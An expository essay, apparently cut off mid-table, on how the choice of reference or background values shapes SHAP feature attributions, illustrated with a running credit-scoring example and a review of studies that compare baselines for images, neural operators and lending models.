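# The Baseline Problem in SHAP: Reference Values, Causal Assumptions and Attributions

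## What SHAP computes and why a missing feature needs a value

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a single input. The model takes in several features, such as income and age for a lender's model or pixels for an image classifier, and returns a number. An attribution method divides the difference between that number and some point of comparison into one share per feature. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is among the most widely used of these methods. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it together with a software package of the same name.

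SHAP computes each feature's share by adding features one at a time and recording how the output changes. This requires leaving some features out, but most models need a value for every feature. Someone has to decide what the model's output should be when it is given an applicant's income but not her age, and the shares depend on that decision.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley published the method of division in 1953, as part of cooperative game theory. A game has a set N of d players and a function v that gives a worth v(S) to every coalition, or subset of players, S. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. Suppose it earns 10 when only Ana works, 20 when only Ben works, 50 when both do and nothing when neither does. How should they split the 50?

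Shapley's answer is to let the players arrive in a random order and pay each one, on average, what their arrival adds. This addition, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), is player i's marginal contribution to the coalition S already in the room. If Ana comes first she adds 10 and Ben then adds 40. If Ben comes first he adds 20 and Ana adds 30. Ana's average is 20 and Ben's is 30. In general, with d players and d! possible orders:

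φᵢ = (1 / d!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where S is the set of players who come before i in that order.

Many orders put the same set S ahead of i, so it is possible to group them and sum over coalitions instead:

φᵢ = the sum, over all coalitions S without i, of w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

Here |S| is the number of players in S, and w(S) is the probability that exactly the members of S precede i in a random order. The members of S can arrive in |S|! ways and the players after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways, out of d! orders in total. With three players, the weight is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions of one, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The two forms always give the same number. The ordering form is easier to estimate with because a program can sample orders at random, whereas exact calculation needs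 v for all 2ᵈ coalitions, about a million for 20 players.

Four properties single this rule out:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the worth of the full set of players. (This takes v(∅), the worth of the empty coalition, to be zero. If it is not, the shares add up to v(N) − v(∅).)
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive equal shares.
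- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so is each player's share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule has all four properties. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sketch the argument. In a game worth 1 when every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise, the null-player property gives zero to everyone outside T, and symmetry and efficiency give each member of T a share of 1/|T|. Every game with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its shares too. The company example is 10 times the game for T = {Ana}, plus 20 times the game for T = {Ben}, plus 20 times the game for T = {Ana, Ben}. Ana gets 10 plus half of the last 20, and Ben gets 20 plus the other half, which matches the averages above.

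Shapley's original list had three axioms, according to *Shapley value*, Sobolev's entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. His efficiency axiom covers both the total to be shared and the share of a null player. It requires that if a group T accounts for the whole worth of every coalition, the members of T share exactly v(T) among themselves. Applying this first to all the players and then to all but a null player shows that the null player's share must be zero.

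### A model is not yet a game

To apply Shapley values to a model f, one treats the features as the players and the prediction as the amount to divide. But f can't be used directly as v, because it takes a complete list of numbers rather than a set of players. Machine-learning models are "not coalitional games by default", as Chen and colleagues put it, so anyone who wants Shapley values has to construct v first. Shapley's theorem takes v as given and doesn't specify how to construct it from f.

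The four properties therefore hold for v, but extending any of them to f requires a separate argument. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) illustrates the gap with a model that adds two features, f = X₁ + X₂. Each feature independently equals 1 or 2. The first equals 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. If an absent feature takes its average value, then for the input (2, 2) the first feature receives an attribution of 1 − p and the second 1 − q. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the attributions are 0.1 and 0.9, although f treats its two inputs identically and both equal 2.

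Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree. They argue that a value far from its mean should get a larger attribution than a value close to its mean, because it does more to push the output away from the average. They also point out that v is not symmetric here, since adding the first feature to an empty coalition raises the output by 0.1 and adding the second raises it by 0.9. Shapley's symmetry property still holds, because it requires equal attributions only when v is symmetric, and v can be asymmetric even when f is symmetric.

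Under the null-player property, a feature that never changes v receives an attribution of zero. The dummy property requires the same for a feature that the model f never uses. Some ways of building v violate the dummy property.

Sundararajan and Najmi's conclusion that the variety of possible constructions ends up "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless" seems too strong. The theorem still holds for each v, and Chen and colleagues stress that every variant satisfies the same axioms relative to its own game. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer one v over another, so it can't justify any particular way of handling absent features.

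### Why the gap needs filling

Nearly all models need a value for every feature in order to run. The first layer of a typical neural network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so every input needs a number. Leaving the income term out of the sum is the same as setting income to 0. A decision tree that splits on income likewise needs an income to choose a branch.

Replacing a missing feature with zero still gives the model a specific value. If a lender's model takes income in pounds, 0 describes an applicant with no income. If the lender has rescaled income so that the mean is 0, the same entry describes an applicant with average income. Even the simplest attribution for a linear model, coefficient times feature value, implicitly compares the input with a case in which that feature is zero, as Chen and colleagues note. They give the example of a linear model of height,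 weight and gender, with zeros standing in for absent features. If male is coded as 0, a man's gender receives an attribution of 0. If male is coded as 1 and the model is adjusted so that every prediction stays the same, his gender receives an attribution of −10.

Entering "unknown" has the same problem, because the model treats it as another category with its own learned effect. In a credit file, that effect would come from past applicants who left the box blank, who may well differ from other applicants. If no past applicant left it blank, the model has had no data from which to learn a sensible effect for "unknown".

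A model can be trained to handle missing features in two ways, both with drawbacks. The first is to blank out features at random during training. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, a survey of 26 explanation methods that work by removing features, observe that a network trained this way learns to treat a zero as a missing entry, where another network would treat it as the number zero. Such a network approximates the best prediction from the remaining features, which is a specific choice of v. This method requires control over training, so it can't be used on a model that somebody else has already built. The second way is to train a separate model for every coalition, which requires up to 2ᵈ models, and Chen and colleagues find it unsatisfying to call the result an explanation of the original model.

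Covert and colleagues set two requirements for removing features from an existing model. When all features are present, the output must equal f(x), and when some are absent, it must not depend on the values they had. The second requirement rules out a few popular techniques, like blurring part of an image, which leaves large shapes such as mountains recognisable. But many fillers meet both requirements, including zeros, averages and random draws.

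### The 2017 definition and its shortcut

Lundberg and Lee derived SHAP from a slightly different list of properties. They considered explanations of the form φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d, where each z is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and showed that six existing methods have this form. They required local accuracy (the terms add up to the prediction), missingness (an absent feature gets no credit) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every coalition, its attribution does not fall). The only explanation of this form with all three properties uses the Shapley values as its attributions. Their theorem assumes that the mapping from presence and absence to model inputs is given in advance, which amounts to taking v as given.

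They defined v(S) as a conditional expectation, v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where x is the explained input, x_S is the part of x that belongs to the features in S, and X is a case drawn at random from the data. This is the model's average output over all cases that agree with x on the present features. They used this average as a substitute because most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. With no features present, v(∅) is the average prediction, and SHAP's attributions add up to the difference between f(x) and that average.

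This is hard to compute because a data set may hold few cases, or none, that match the applicant on several features at once. Lundberg and Lee therefore offered two simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent, knowing the present ones reveals nothing about the absent ones, so one can draw the absent values from the whole data set. If the model is also linear, averaging over many draws gives the same result as plugging in the mean of each absent feature, so a single model evaluation is enough.

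The first step is exact when features are independent, but when they are correlated it generally changes v and therefore the attributions. Real features are usually correlated, so Kernel SHAP, the 2017 paper's general-purpose algorithm, estimated a different quantity from the one the paper defined. Covert and colleagues describe the shortcut as the software's default behaviour, and it has stayed in use because it is convenient. According to *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023), practitioners commonly prefer conventions that are simple to estimate, and the conditional one needs more complex and error-prone procedures. Janzing and colleagues argue that the shortcut is in fact the right definition.

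### Four value functions

A value function is a rule that assigns v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are present. Four value functions matter most for SHAP. In their definitions, A denotes the absent features, those not in S, and E denotes an average over randomly drawn cases.

- Single-reference value: v(S) = f(x_S, r_A). The absent features take their values from one complete input r, the reference input, which many authors call a baseline.
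- Marginal value: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_A)]. The absent features take their values from randomly drawn cases, without regard to the present features, and v(S) is the average output.
- Conditional value: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The average runs only over cases that share the present features' values.
- Causal value: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. One sets the present features from outside and lets the absent ones respond according to a causal graph of the real world. The do(…) is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for setting a variable, as opposed to observing it, and the formula appears in this form in the online text *Shapley Explanations*.

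In practice, the marginal value is an average over a finite set of inputs called the background data, which is often a sample of the training set. Some older methods instead draw each absent feature separately, either from its own distribution or uniformly from its range, which also discards the correlations among the absent features.

The names vary between papers. Sundararajan and Najmi call the attributions that result from the single-reference, marginal and conditional values Baseline Shapley, Random Baseline Shapley and Conditional Expectations Shapley, respectively. Other authors call the conditional value "observational" and the marginal value "interventional". "Interventional" is easy to misread because the intervention is on the model's inputs, not on the real-world quantities they describe. Chen and colleagues prefer "marginal" for this reason. The SHAP software's documentation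 still uses "interventional" as the name of an option for tree models, which requires the user to supply background data.

### A running example

A small credit model makes it possible to compare the value functions by hand. It receives two features, an applicant's years in her current job and her income, and computes the score

f = 2 × income.

Years in job is an input to the model but has no effect on the score. Both features are measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. Across applicants, the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, so people who have been in their jobs longer tend to earn more. The correlation alone doesn't establish whether long service raises pay, for example, or age increases both.

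The applicant is at (years 1, income 1). Her score is 2, and the average score across all applicants is 0.

With two features there are only two orders of arrival, and the attribution of years in job is

φ(years) = ½ [v({years}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({years, income}) − v({income})].

Most of this formula is the same for any value function. With both features present, v is her actual score, 2. With only income present, v is also 2, because the score does not depend on the value filled in for years in job. The second bracket is therefore zero, which leaves φ(years) = ½ [v({years}) − v(∅)]. Income receives the rest of the difference between v(∅) and 2. Years in job thus earns credit only if the model's output with only her years in job present differs from its output with no features present.

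## Filling gaps from a single reference input

The single-reference value, v(S) = f(x_S, r_A), fills every absent feature from one reference input r, so the model runs only once per coalition. With no features present, the model runs on r itself, so v(∅) = f(r) and the attributions add up to f(x) − f(r). Someone who uses this value function is asking why the model returned f(x) rather than f(r).

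In the credit example, the score is 2 × income and the applicant is at (years 1, income 1), with a score of 2. If the reference is the average applicant, (0, 0), then v(∅) and v({years}) are both 0, so years in job receives 0 and income receives 2. If the reference is instead a better-paid applicant, (0, 2), whose score is 4, then v(∅) and v({years}) are both 4, so years in job again receives 0 but income receives −2. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, but income's attribution changes sign because she earns more than the first reference and less than the second.

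Years in job receives zero whatever the reference, because the model never uses it, so switching it from r to x can't change the output. The single-reference value therefore has the dummy property. Sundararajan and Najmi confirmed this on a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features. All seven received zero.

If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then feature i's attribution is φᵢ = gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(rᵢ), which depends on the reference only through rᵢ. In a linear model, this is the coefficient times (xᵢ − rᵢ), so its sign flips when rᵢ moves from one side of xᵢ to the other. When features interact, an attribution also depends on the reference's values for the other features, which makes the effect of changing the reference harder to predict.

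In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a similar example on a larger scale, from work by Mamalakis and colleagues on a network that estimates the average global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a map of zeros as the reference, the attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C, and they spread across the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880, they explain what made 2022 warmer than the pre-industrial period, and land and mid-latitude oceans stand out. With a map for 2025, the attributions are small because the network's outputs for 2022 and 2025 differ by only 0.3 °C.

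### A uniqueness theorem that leaves the reference open

Sundararajan and Najmi offer a uniqueness theorem about f itself, where Shapley's is about v. It concerns methods that take a model, an explained input and a reference, and return one attribution per feature. They show that Baseline Shapley, which uses the single-reference value, is the only such method with five properties (plus some minor technical conditions). Two of them are the dummy property and linearity, applied to models instead of games. The other three are:

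- Symmetry: if the model treats two features identically, and they have equal values in x and equal values in r, they receive equal attributions.
- Affine scale invariance: a change of units or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions alone, provided the model changes to match.
- Demand monotonicity: if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature's value in x never lowers its attribution.

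The theorem also requires efficiency. Their statement of the theorem omits this condition, but the result it rests on includes it. Without efficiency, a method that gave every feature zero would pass all five tests. The symmetry condition is weaker than the one they applied to the model X₁ + X₂ in the previous section. The two features in that model had different averages, so using those averages as the reference gives the features different values in r, and the weaker condition allows unequal attributions.

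The proof converts the problem into one that economists had already solved. In a cost-sharing problem, several parties demand different amounts of something and must split the total cost, which never falls as demand rises. The proof uses scale invariance to shift and flip each feature so that the reference becomes zero and every value in x is zero or positive. It then uses linearity to write the model as the difference between two models that never decrease, by adding a steep enough linear function and subtracting it again. Each of these models defines a cost-sharing problem, and a 1999 theorem by Friedman and Moulin determines the shares in both.

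Shapley's original four properties are not enough to single out Baseline Shapley. In his games a player is either in or out, but a feature such as income can take any value between r and x, and infinitely many methods for such features have all four properties. One of them is integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks. It moves all the features together along a straight line from r to x, and the attribution to feature i is (xᵢ − rᵢ) times the model's average slope in that feature along the line. For the model (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), with reference (0, 0), Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. Sundararajan and Najmi show that integrated gradients is also unique if proportionality replaces demand monotonicity. Proportionality means that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the attributions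 are proportional to the feature values. The case for Baseline Shapley over integrated gradients therefore depends on preferring demand monotonicity to proportionality.

The theorem does not help in choosing r. It holds whether r is the average applicant or the better-paid one, although income's attribution is 2 in one case and −2 in the other.

Sundararajan and Najmi also prove that for any x and r, there is a feature distribution under which conditional averaging gives almost the same attributions as using r as the reference. In this distribution, each feature independently equals its value in x with a small probability ε, and its value in r otherwise. Because the features are independent, fixing the present ones at x doesn't change the distribution of the absent ones, which nearly always take their values from r. As ε shrinks, v(S) approaches f(x_S, r_A). With reference (0, 2) and ε =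 0.01, the average score under this distribution is 3.98, so income receives −1.98, close to the −2 above.

The population is invented, though, and about 98% of its members are copies of the reference. The lemma shows that the conditional formula includes every reference as a limiting case, but it gives no reason to think that averaging over real applicants would reproduce any of them.

### Features that match the reference receive zero

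If x and r agree on a feature, switching it from absent to present changes nothing in any coalition, so its attribution is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi use this to limit an explanation to features a person can change. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan can finish high school but can't become younger. If the reference has the same age as her, age receives zero, and the whole difference in score is attributed to features she could change. Her age is still an input to every run of the model and can affect the other features' attributions.

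This suits an applicant who wants advice, but it would badly mislead an auditor looking for age discrimination, because age would get an attribution of zero even if the model relied heavily on it. Sundararajan and Najmi accept that choosing and interpreting a reference is extra work for the user, and that sometimes no reference is clearly better than another.

The same property can hide important features when r is supposed to stand for missing information. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, in Distill) studied references for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Against an all-black reference, black pixels receive no attribution, even when they make up the object the network recognised. The article also describes a patient with a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal. If the reference is zero for every feature,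 blood sugar receives no credit for the model's prediction of high risk.

The Distill study used integrated gradients rather than Shapley values, but both methods give zero attribution to a feature that equals its reference value. In integrated gradients the factor xᵢ − rᵢ is zero, and in Baseline Shapley the two fillings are identical. The study's other findings are weaker evidence about SHAP because, as Higgs and colleagues note, the two methods are only guaranteed to agree for additive models and can diverge where features interact strongly.

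Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a fault only when a researcher fails to state the reference or presents the result as the only correct attribution. That seems right for an explicit comparison between two applicants. The argument is less satisfying when the reader wants to know whether the whale's black skin mattered to the network, because stating that the reference was black doesn't answer that question.

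### Black, blurred and random images

Any single-colour reference gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour, so Sturmfels and colleagues tried less uniform references. One was the image farthest from the original, which sets each pixel to the more distant end of its range. No pixel matches its reference value, but the reference contains a lot of information about the original. Another was a blurred copy. Blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so the attributions favour edges and fine texture. Both references, like Gaussian noise centred on the original, depend on the image being explained, so they fail the second requirement of Covert and colleagues.

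A reference of uniform random noise gives every pixel a random colour, so it avoids consistently under-crediting pixels of one particular colour. Some pixels will still match the original by chance and receive too little credit, which leaves speckles in the attribution map. Averaging over many random references reduces the speckles but takes more computation.

To compare the options, Sturmfels and colleagues took 1,000 correctly classified images, deleted the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how quickly the output for the correct class fell. Uniform noise and references from the training images did better than most of the others. The blurred reference did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them. Because the test replaces deleted pixels with averages or blurred values, the evaluation also requires choosing a filler, and that choice may favour the reference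 that resembles it. In a second test, which deleted a box around the centre of the attributions, all the references performed about equally and only slightly better than a map of random noise, and the authors did not name a best reference.

Sarpong and Commey wrongly cite this study as evidence that a zero and a mean reference can disagree on the sign of most attributions. The credit example shows that such disagreement is possible, but this study's maps plot absolute values, which hide the sign. The study also used averages only to delete pixels in the tests, never as a reference.

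More recent comparisons on images differ in how much the choice of reference matters. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a measure on which higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero reference, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Scores for the paper's own method, which follows a different path from the reference to the image, varied only between 0.314 and 0.345. That method did best with the zero reference, which was the worst for ordinary integrated gradients, so a ranking of references from one attribution method may not hold for another.

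*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared twelve references for another variant of the method. Constant-colour references stayed within 8.4% of one another on two measures of how well the attributions locate the object. But on one measure of stability, a random-colour reference scored about 130 times as high as a zero reference in one network and almost the same in another. The effects of the remaining references also varied between networks, with no consistent pattern.

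*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) objects that black references not only miss the importance of dark regions but also make the whole image much darker than the photographs the network was trained on. The paper proposes using noise centred on mid-grey and clipped to the valid range of pixel values. This needs no training data, and a user can take either one draw or the average of sixteen. The noise reduces the problem with dark regions, but it is no more like a photograph than a black image is.

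### A reference on the decision boundary

A lender usually cares whether a score is above or below a cut-off. Suppose this lender requires a score of at least 3 and refuses the applicant because she scores 2. With the average applicant as the baseline, her income receives an attribution of +2, so it seems to have helped her, even though it is the only reason she was refused.

Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, propose choosing a reference on the decision boundary. They call a value α neutral if the decision depends on whether the output is above or below α, and look for a reference with f(r) = α. The attributions then add up to the applicant's score minus the cut-off. With α = 3, her income receives an attribution of −1.

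Many inputs usually lie on the boundary, so a second rule is needed to select one. For a single-layer network, this rule sets every feature with a positive weight to the same percentile p of its own distribution, and every other feature to percentile 1 − p. The output is at its lowest possible value when p = 0 and its highest when p = 1, so if it changes continuously in between, it must equal α at some p. The proof assumes that the network's activation function is continuous and never decreases (or never increases). It also assumes that each feature has a continuous distribution with no gaps, which is not true of yes-or-no features.

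In the credit example, the rule sets income to 1.5, at about the 93rd percentile. Years in job has no weight, so it is set to −1.5, the 7th percentile. The reference is therefore someone with a very high income and very few years in the job, which is unusual when the two are positively correlated. This does no harm here because the model doesn't use years in job. If a model used both features with opposite signs, the reference could be unlike any real applicant, because the rule sets each feature's value from its own distribution separately.

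For deeper networks, Izzo and colleagues treat each unit as a small single-layer network and work backwards from the output, finding the neutral point for each unit in turn. This produces many references, each feeding a different copy of a first-layer unit, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers. The method still compares an applicant with the cut-off, but it no longer gives a single reference applicant whom a lender could describe.

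They tested the references on 100 synthetic data sets with five independent features each and on a sample from a credit-card data set with 23 features, with mixed results. As they removed features, only the neutral reference brought the model's confidence steadily down to zero. This nearly follows from how they chose that reference, which has an output of 0.5, the point of no confidence either way. In a separate test, they replaced the top-ranked features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much its performance fell. References from the data did best on the synthetic sets, followed by zero and the neutral reference. The neutral reference did best on the credit-card data.

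*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It disputes the advice, given with integrated gradients, to check that the reference produces an output near zero. A black image doesn't meet that condition for a model that draws boxes around objects, and the paper argues that it is almost impossible to find a neutral input that also produces a neutral output. It recommends choosing r from the inputs alone, according to what the user wants to compare. But a lender with a fixed cut-off may want to compare with that cut-off, and in that case Izzo and colleagues have the stronger argument.

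### Learning the reference from the model

Another proposal is to let the model's behaviour determine which value counts as absent. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, start from a small example with an interaction:

f = w (x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), at x = (3, 4).

The output is w. With reference (2, 3), the product is zero unless both features are present, so each receives w/2. With reference (1, 1), the four values are v(∅) = 2w, v({p}) = −2w, v({q}) = −w and v({p, q}) = w. Feature p changes the output by −4w if added first and by 2w if added second, so it receives −w instead of w/2. Feature q changes the output by −3w if added first and by 3w if added second, so it receives 0 instead of w/2.

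Ren and colleagues regard (2, 3) as correct and (1, 1) as incorrect. Their argument uses interaction effects, which economists call Harsanyi dividends. The effect of a group of features is what the group adds beyond the effects of all its smaller subgroups:

U(S) = the sum, over all subsets T of S, of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T).

A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its equal shares of the effects it takes part in. With reference (2, 3), the only non-zero effect is w, for the pair. With (1, 1), there are four: 2w for the empty set, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. Ren and colleagues call these effects "causal patterns", although the effects describe the model's arithmetic, not causes in the world. Ren and colleagues define true absence as the state that triggers the fewest patterns, and prove that for products like this one, each wrong reference value can double the number of patterns.

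Searching for the reference with the fewest patterns takes exponential time, so they train r to shrink the effects that appear when few features are present. To test how well different fillers remove information, they divide each image into an 8-by-8 grid, hide a random set of squares and add up the sizes of all the patterns in the masked image. They subtract the total for white noise and divide the result by the total for the original image. A low ratio indicates that masking removed most of the original patterns and created few new ones.

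| Filler | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned | 0.22 | 0.12 |

With a zero reference, the masked digits contain more pattern strength than the originals, even after the subtraction for noise. A mean reference is far better than zero on digits but worse on photographs, so neither is a safe default. These results come from only 20 images per data set.

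The learned reference does better on both, but it was trained to do nearly the same thing that the test measures. The ratio is also flawed because a filler would score better if it also erased the patterns among the unmasked squares, which should survive.

Ren and colleagues also tested the learned references on formulas with known answers. On 100 synthetic functions, the learned references matched the correct ones for about 98% of the variables. The correct value was either 0 or 1, and a learned value counted as a match if it fell on the same side of 0.5. On another synthetic set, all the Shapley values computed with learned references were correct, compared with 83% for a zero reference and 73% for the mean. These results show that the training can find the state with the fewest patterns, but they can't show that this is the right definition of absence, because the correct answers were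 based on the same definition.

Some evidence supports this definition. Ren and colleagues found that white noise triggers far fewer strong patterns than normal images do, which fits the idea that a network should have little to respond to when information is missing. The definition also works well for models that depend on several features at once, such as a bird detector that needs a forehead, eyes and a beak.

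The criterion works much less well when any one of several conditions is enough to produce the output. For example, suppose an alarm sounds if either of two smoke detectors is triggered. The natural absent state is both detectors being quiet, but using it as the reference produces five non-zero patterns across the four possible inputs, not counting the constant term. Using "both triggered" produces only one. The criterion therefore selects "both triggered", which treats smoke as the absence of information. When a single detector then sets off the alarm, both detectors receive an attribution of zero, because the alarm would also have sounded in the reference state.

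A similar problem arises if each input can have its own reference, which Ren and colleagues allow. If the explained input is used as its own reference, only a constant term remains and every feature receives an attribution of zero. Training one reference for many inputs avoids this extreme case, but it doesn't fix the problem with the alarm.

On real data, the correct attributions are unknown. For a model that predicts whether people earn over $50,000 a year, Ren and colleagues prefer their own attributions partly because these rank occupation above marital status, an ordering they find somewhat consistent with life experience. But a model may well rely on marital status, and a faithful explanation would have to report it. The learned reference also has a practical drawback, because users would compare an applicant with values that nobody chose and that may have no meaning outside the model.

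### Scores that cannot choose between references

A common way to evaluate attributions is to check whether they predict how the model's output changes as features are added or removed. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) tested this on neural operators, networks that learn to solve physical equations. One of their models predicts the pressure of a fluid moving through porous ground from a map of the ground's permeability. They computed attributions with absent areas set first to zero and then to the map's average. Their faithfulness score compares v(S) with the sum of the attributions in S, over 10,000 random coalitions. On a grid of 1,024 cells, the median score was 0.950 with zero and 0.985 with the average, and they conclude that the choice makes no meaningful difference to faithfulness.

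The zero and average references produced very different attribution maps, with a median correlation of −0.24 for this model and −0.02 for a second one, which predicts how a substance spreads through soil. The maps differ because zero permeability blocks the flow, so a zero reference gives credit to the cells that let fluid reach the point of interest. With average permeability, fluid can flow everywhere, and the whole map contributes.

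Both versions can score well because the test compares each set of attributions with its own value function, v. A high score shows that the attributions summarise v accurately, but not whether v suits the user's question. Stiller and colleagues advise researchers to report the reference with every attribution, and to avoid a reference of zero where zero is not a physically valid value, as is the case for permeability.

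Tests with people suggest a different ranking from the automatic scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including a zero and a mean reference, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. On a deletion test, where lower is better, the zero reference scored 0.11, the best of the eight, and the mean reference scored 0.19. But with the zero reference, the odds that a participant would rate an explanation as clear were 43% below average. The mean reference raised the odds of greater confidence by 49% compared with showing no explanation. Neither reference had a measurable effect on whether participants made the right decision.

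## Averaging over a set of reference inputs

A user who has no reason to prefer one reference input can use many and average the results. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest this for cases in which no single reference is compelling, and the marginal value does exactly this. With background data made up of m inputs,

v(S) = (1/m) × the sum, over all m background inputs r, of f(x_S, r_A).

The attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the background data.

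*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) proves that each feature's attribution is the average of its attributions against the individual references. This holds because Shapley values are linear in the value function v, which is here an average of m single-reference value functions. A feature that the model never uses receives zero against every reference and therefore zero on average, so the marginal value has the dummy property.

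If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then φᵢ is gᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of gᵢ(rᵢ) over the background data. In a linear model with coefficient βᵢ, this becomes

φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − the background mean of feature i).

In the credit example, the score is 2 × income and the applicant's income is 1. If the background data are all applicants, whose mean income is 0, her income receives an attribution of 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. If the background data are a better-paid group with a mean income of 2, it receives 2 × (1 − 2) = −2. Years in job receives zero in both cases.

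Using a single reference at the mean therefore works for linear models, but not for nonlinear ones. *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) uses the example f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, where both features are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The output at the mean input, (0, 0), is 1, but the average output is 2. For the input (0, 0), a reference at the mean gives both features an attribution of zero, while averaging over the population gives x₁ an attribution of −1.

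### Choosing whom to compare with

Merrick and Taly treat the background data as the comparison group in a contrastive question. They draw on the view in cognitive psychology that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with normal ones. If grading software gives an essay a B+, for example, Merrick and Taly would compare it with the essays that received an A−, not with every essay submitted.

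They tested this on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. It gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, which was too high for acceptance. When the reference set was all applications, which had an average score of 0.14, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00. When the reference set was only accepted applications, which averaged 0.05, recently opened accounts received 0.11 and the other three received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The differences are small but much larger than the sampling error, which was at most 0.0007. An applicant who saw only the first set of attributions would conclude that her credit score and debts had nothing to do with the refusal.

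Amazon Web Services' *SHAP Baselines for Explainability* similarly suggests a baseline of either an average applicant or, to explain a rejection, applicants from a similar demographic background. If everyone in the comparison group is the same age as the applicant, age receives an attribution of zero, just as it does with a single reference applicant of the same age.

To explain why a model returned f(x) rather than its average prediction f₀, Hentschel proposes using only real cases whose predictions are close to f₀ as the background. The full data set has the same average prediction, but it includes cases with predictions far above and far below it. In his example, f₀ is 2, and cases with predictions near 2 tend to have an above-average x₂. With about 100 of these cases as the background, the attributions averaged 0.62 for x₁ and −0.56 for x₂ over a million explained inputs. With the whole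 population as the background, both averages would be zero.

Both backgrounds therefore give attributions that sum to the same gap, f(x) − f₀, but they divide it differently. Hentschel calls his version canonical, but either version answers his question. His version also gives a negative attribution to an x₂ that is exactly average, which users may find hard to interpret.

The idea is more persuasive for a lender with a cut-off, and Hentschel lets a decision threshold replace f₀. If the lender requires a score of 3, the background would be real applicants who scored about 3. Their incomes are close to 1.5, so the applicant's income receives −1, the same as with the neutral reference of Izzo and colleagues. But years in job is −1.5 in that reference and averages 0.75 among the real applicants near the cut-off.

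### When positive and negative attributions cancel

Large effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. Suppose half the background applicants have an income of 0 and half have an income of 2. The applicant's income of 1 gets an attribution of 2 against the first half and −2 against the second, so its average attribution is zero, even though the model uses only income.

Merrick and Taly found that the average can hide large attributions in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of day received an average attribution of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest absolute attribution of any feature in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual references. They recommend looking at the spread before relying on the mean, and they also try clustering references that give similar attributions. In a model that predicts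 high earnings, one person's capital gains received an attribution of −0.03 on average, but −0.70 against a cluster containing 4.4% of the references.

Cancellation also helps explain a more serious objection. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) describe a small decision tree with two binary features. The tree returns 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, it returns −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. The input being explained is (1, 1), and all four possible inputs are equally likely.

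| Reference | Output at the reference | Attribution of first feature | Attribution of second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
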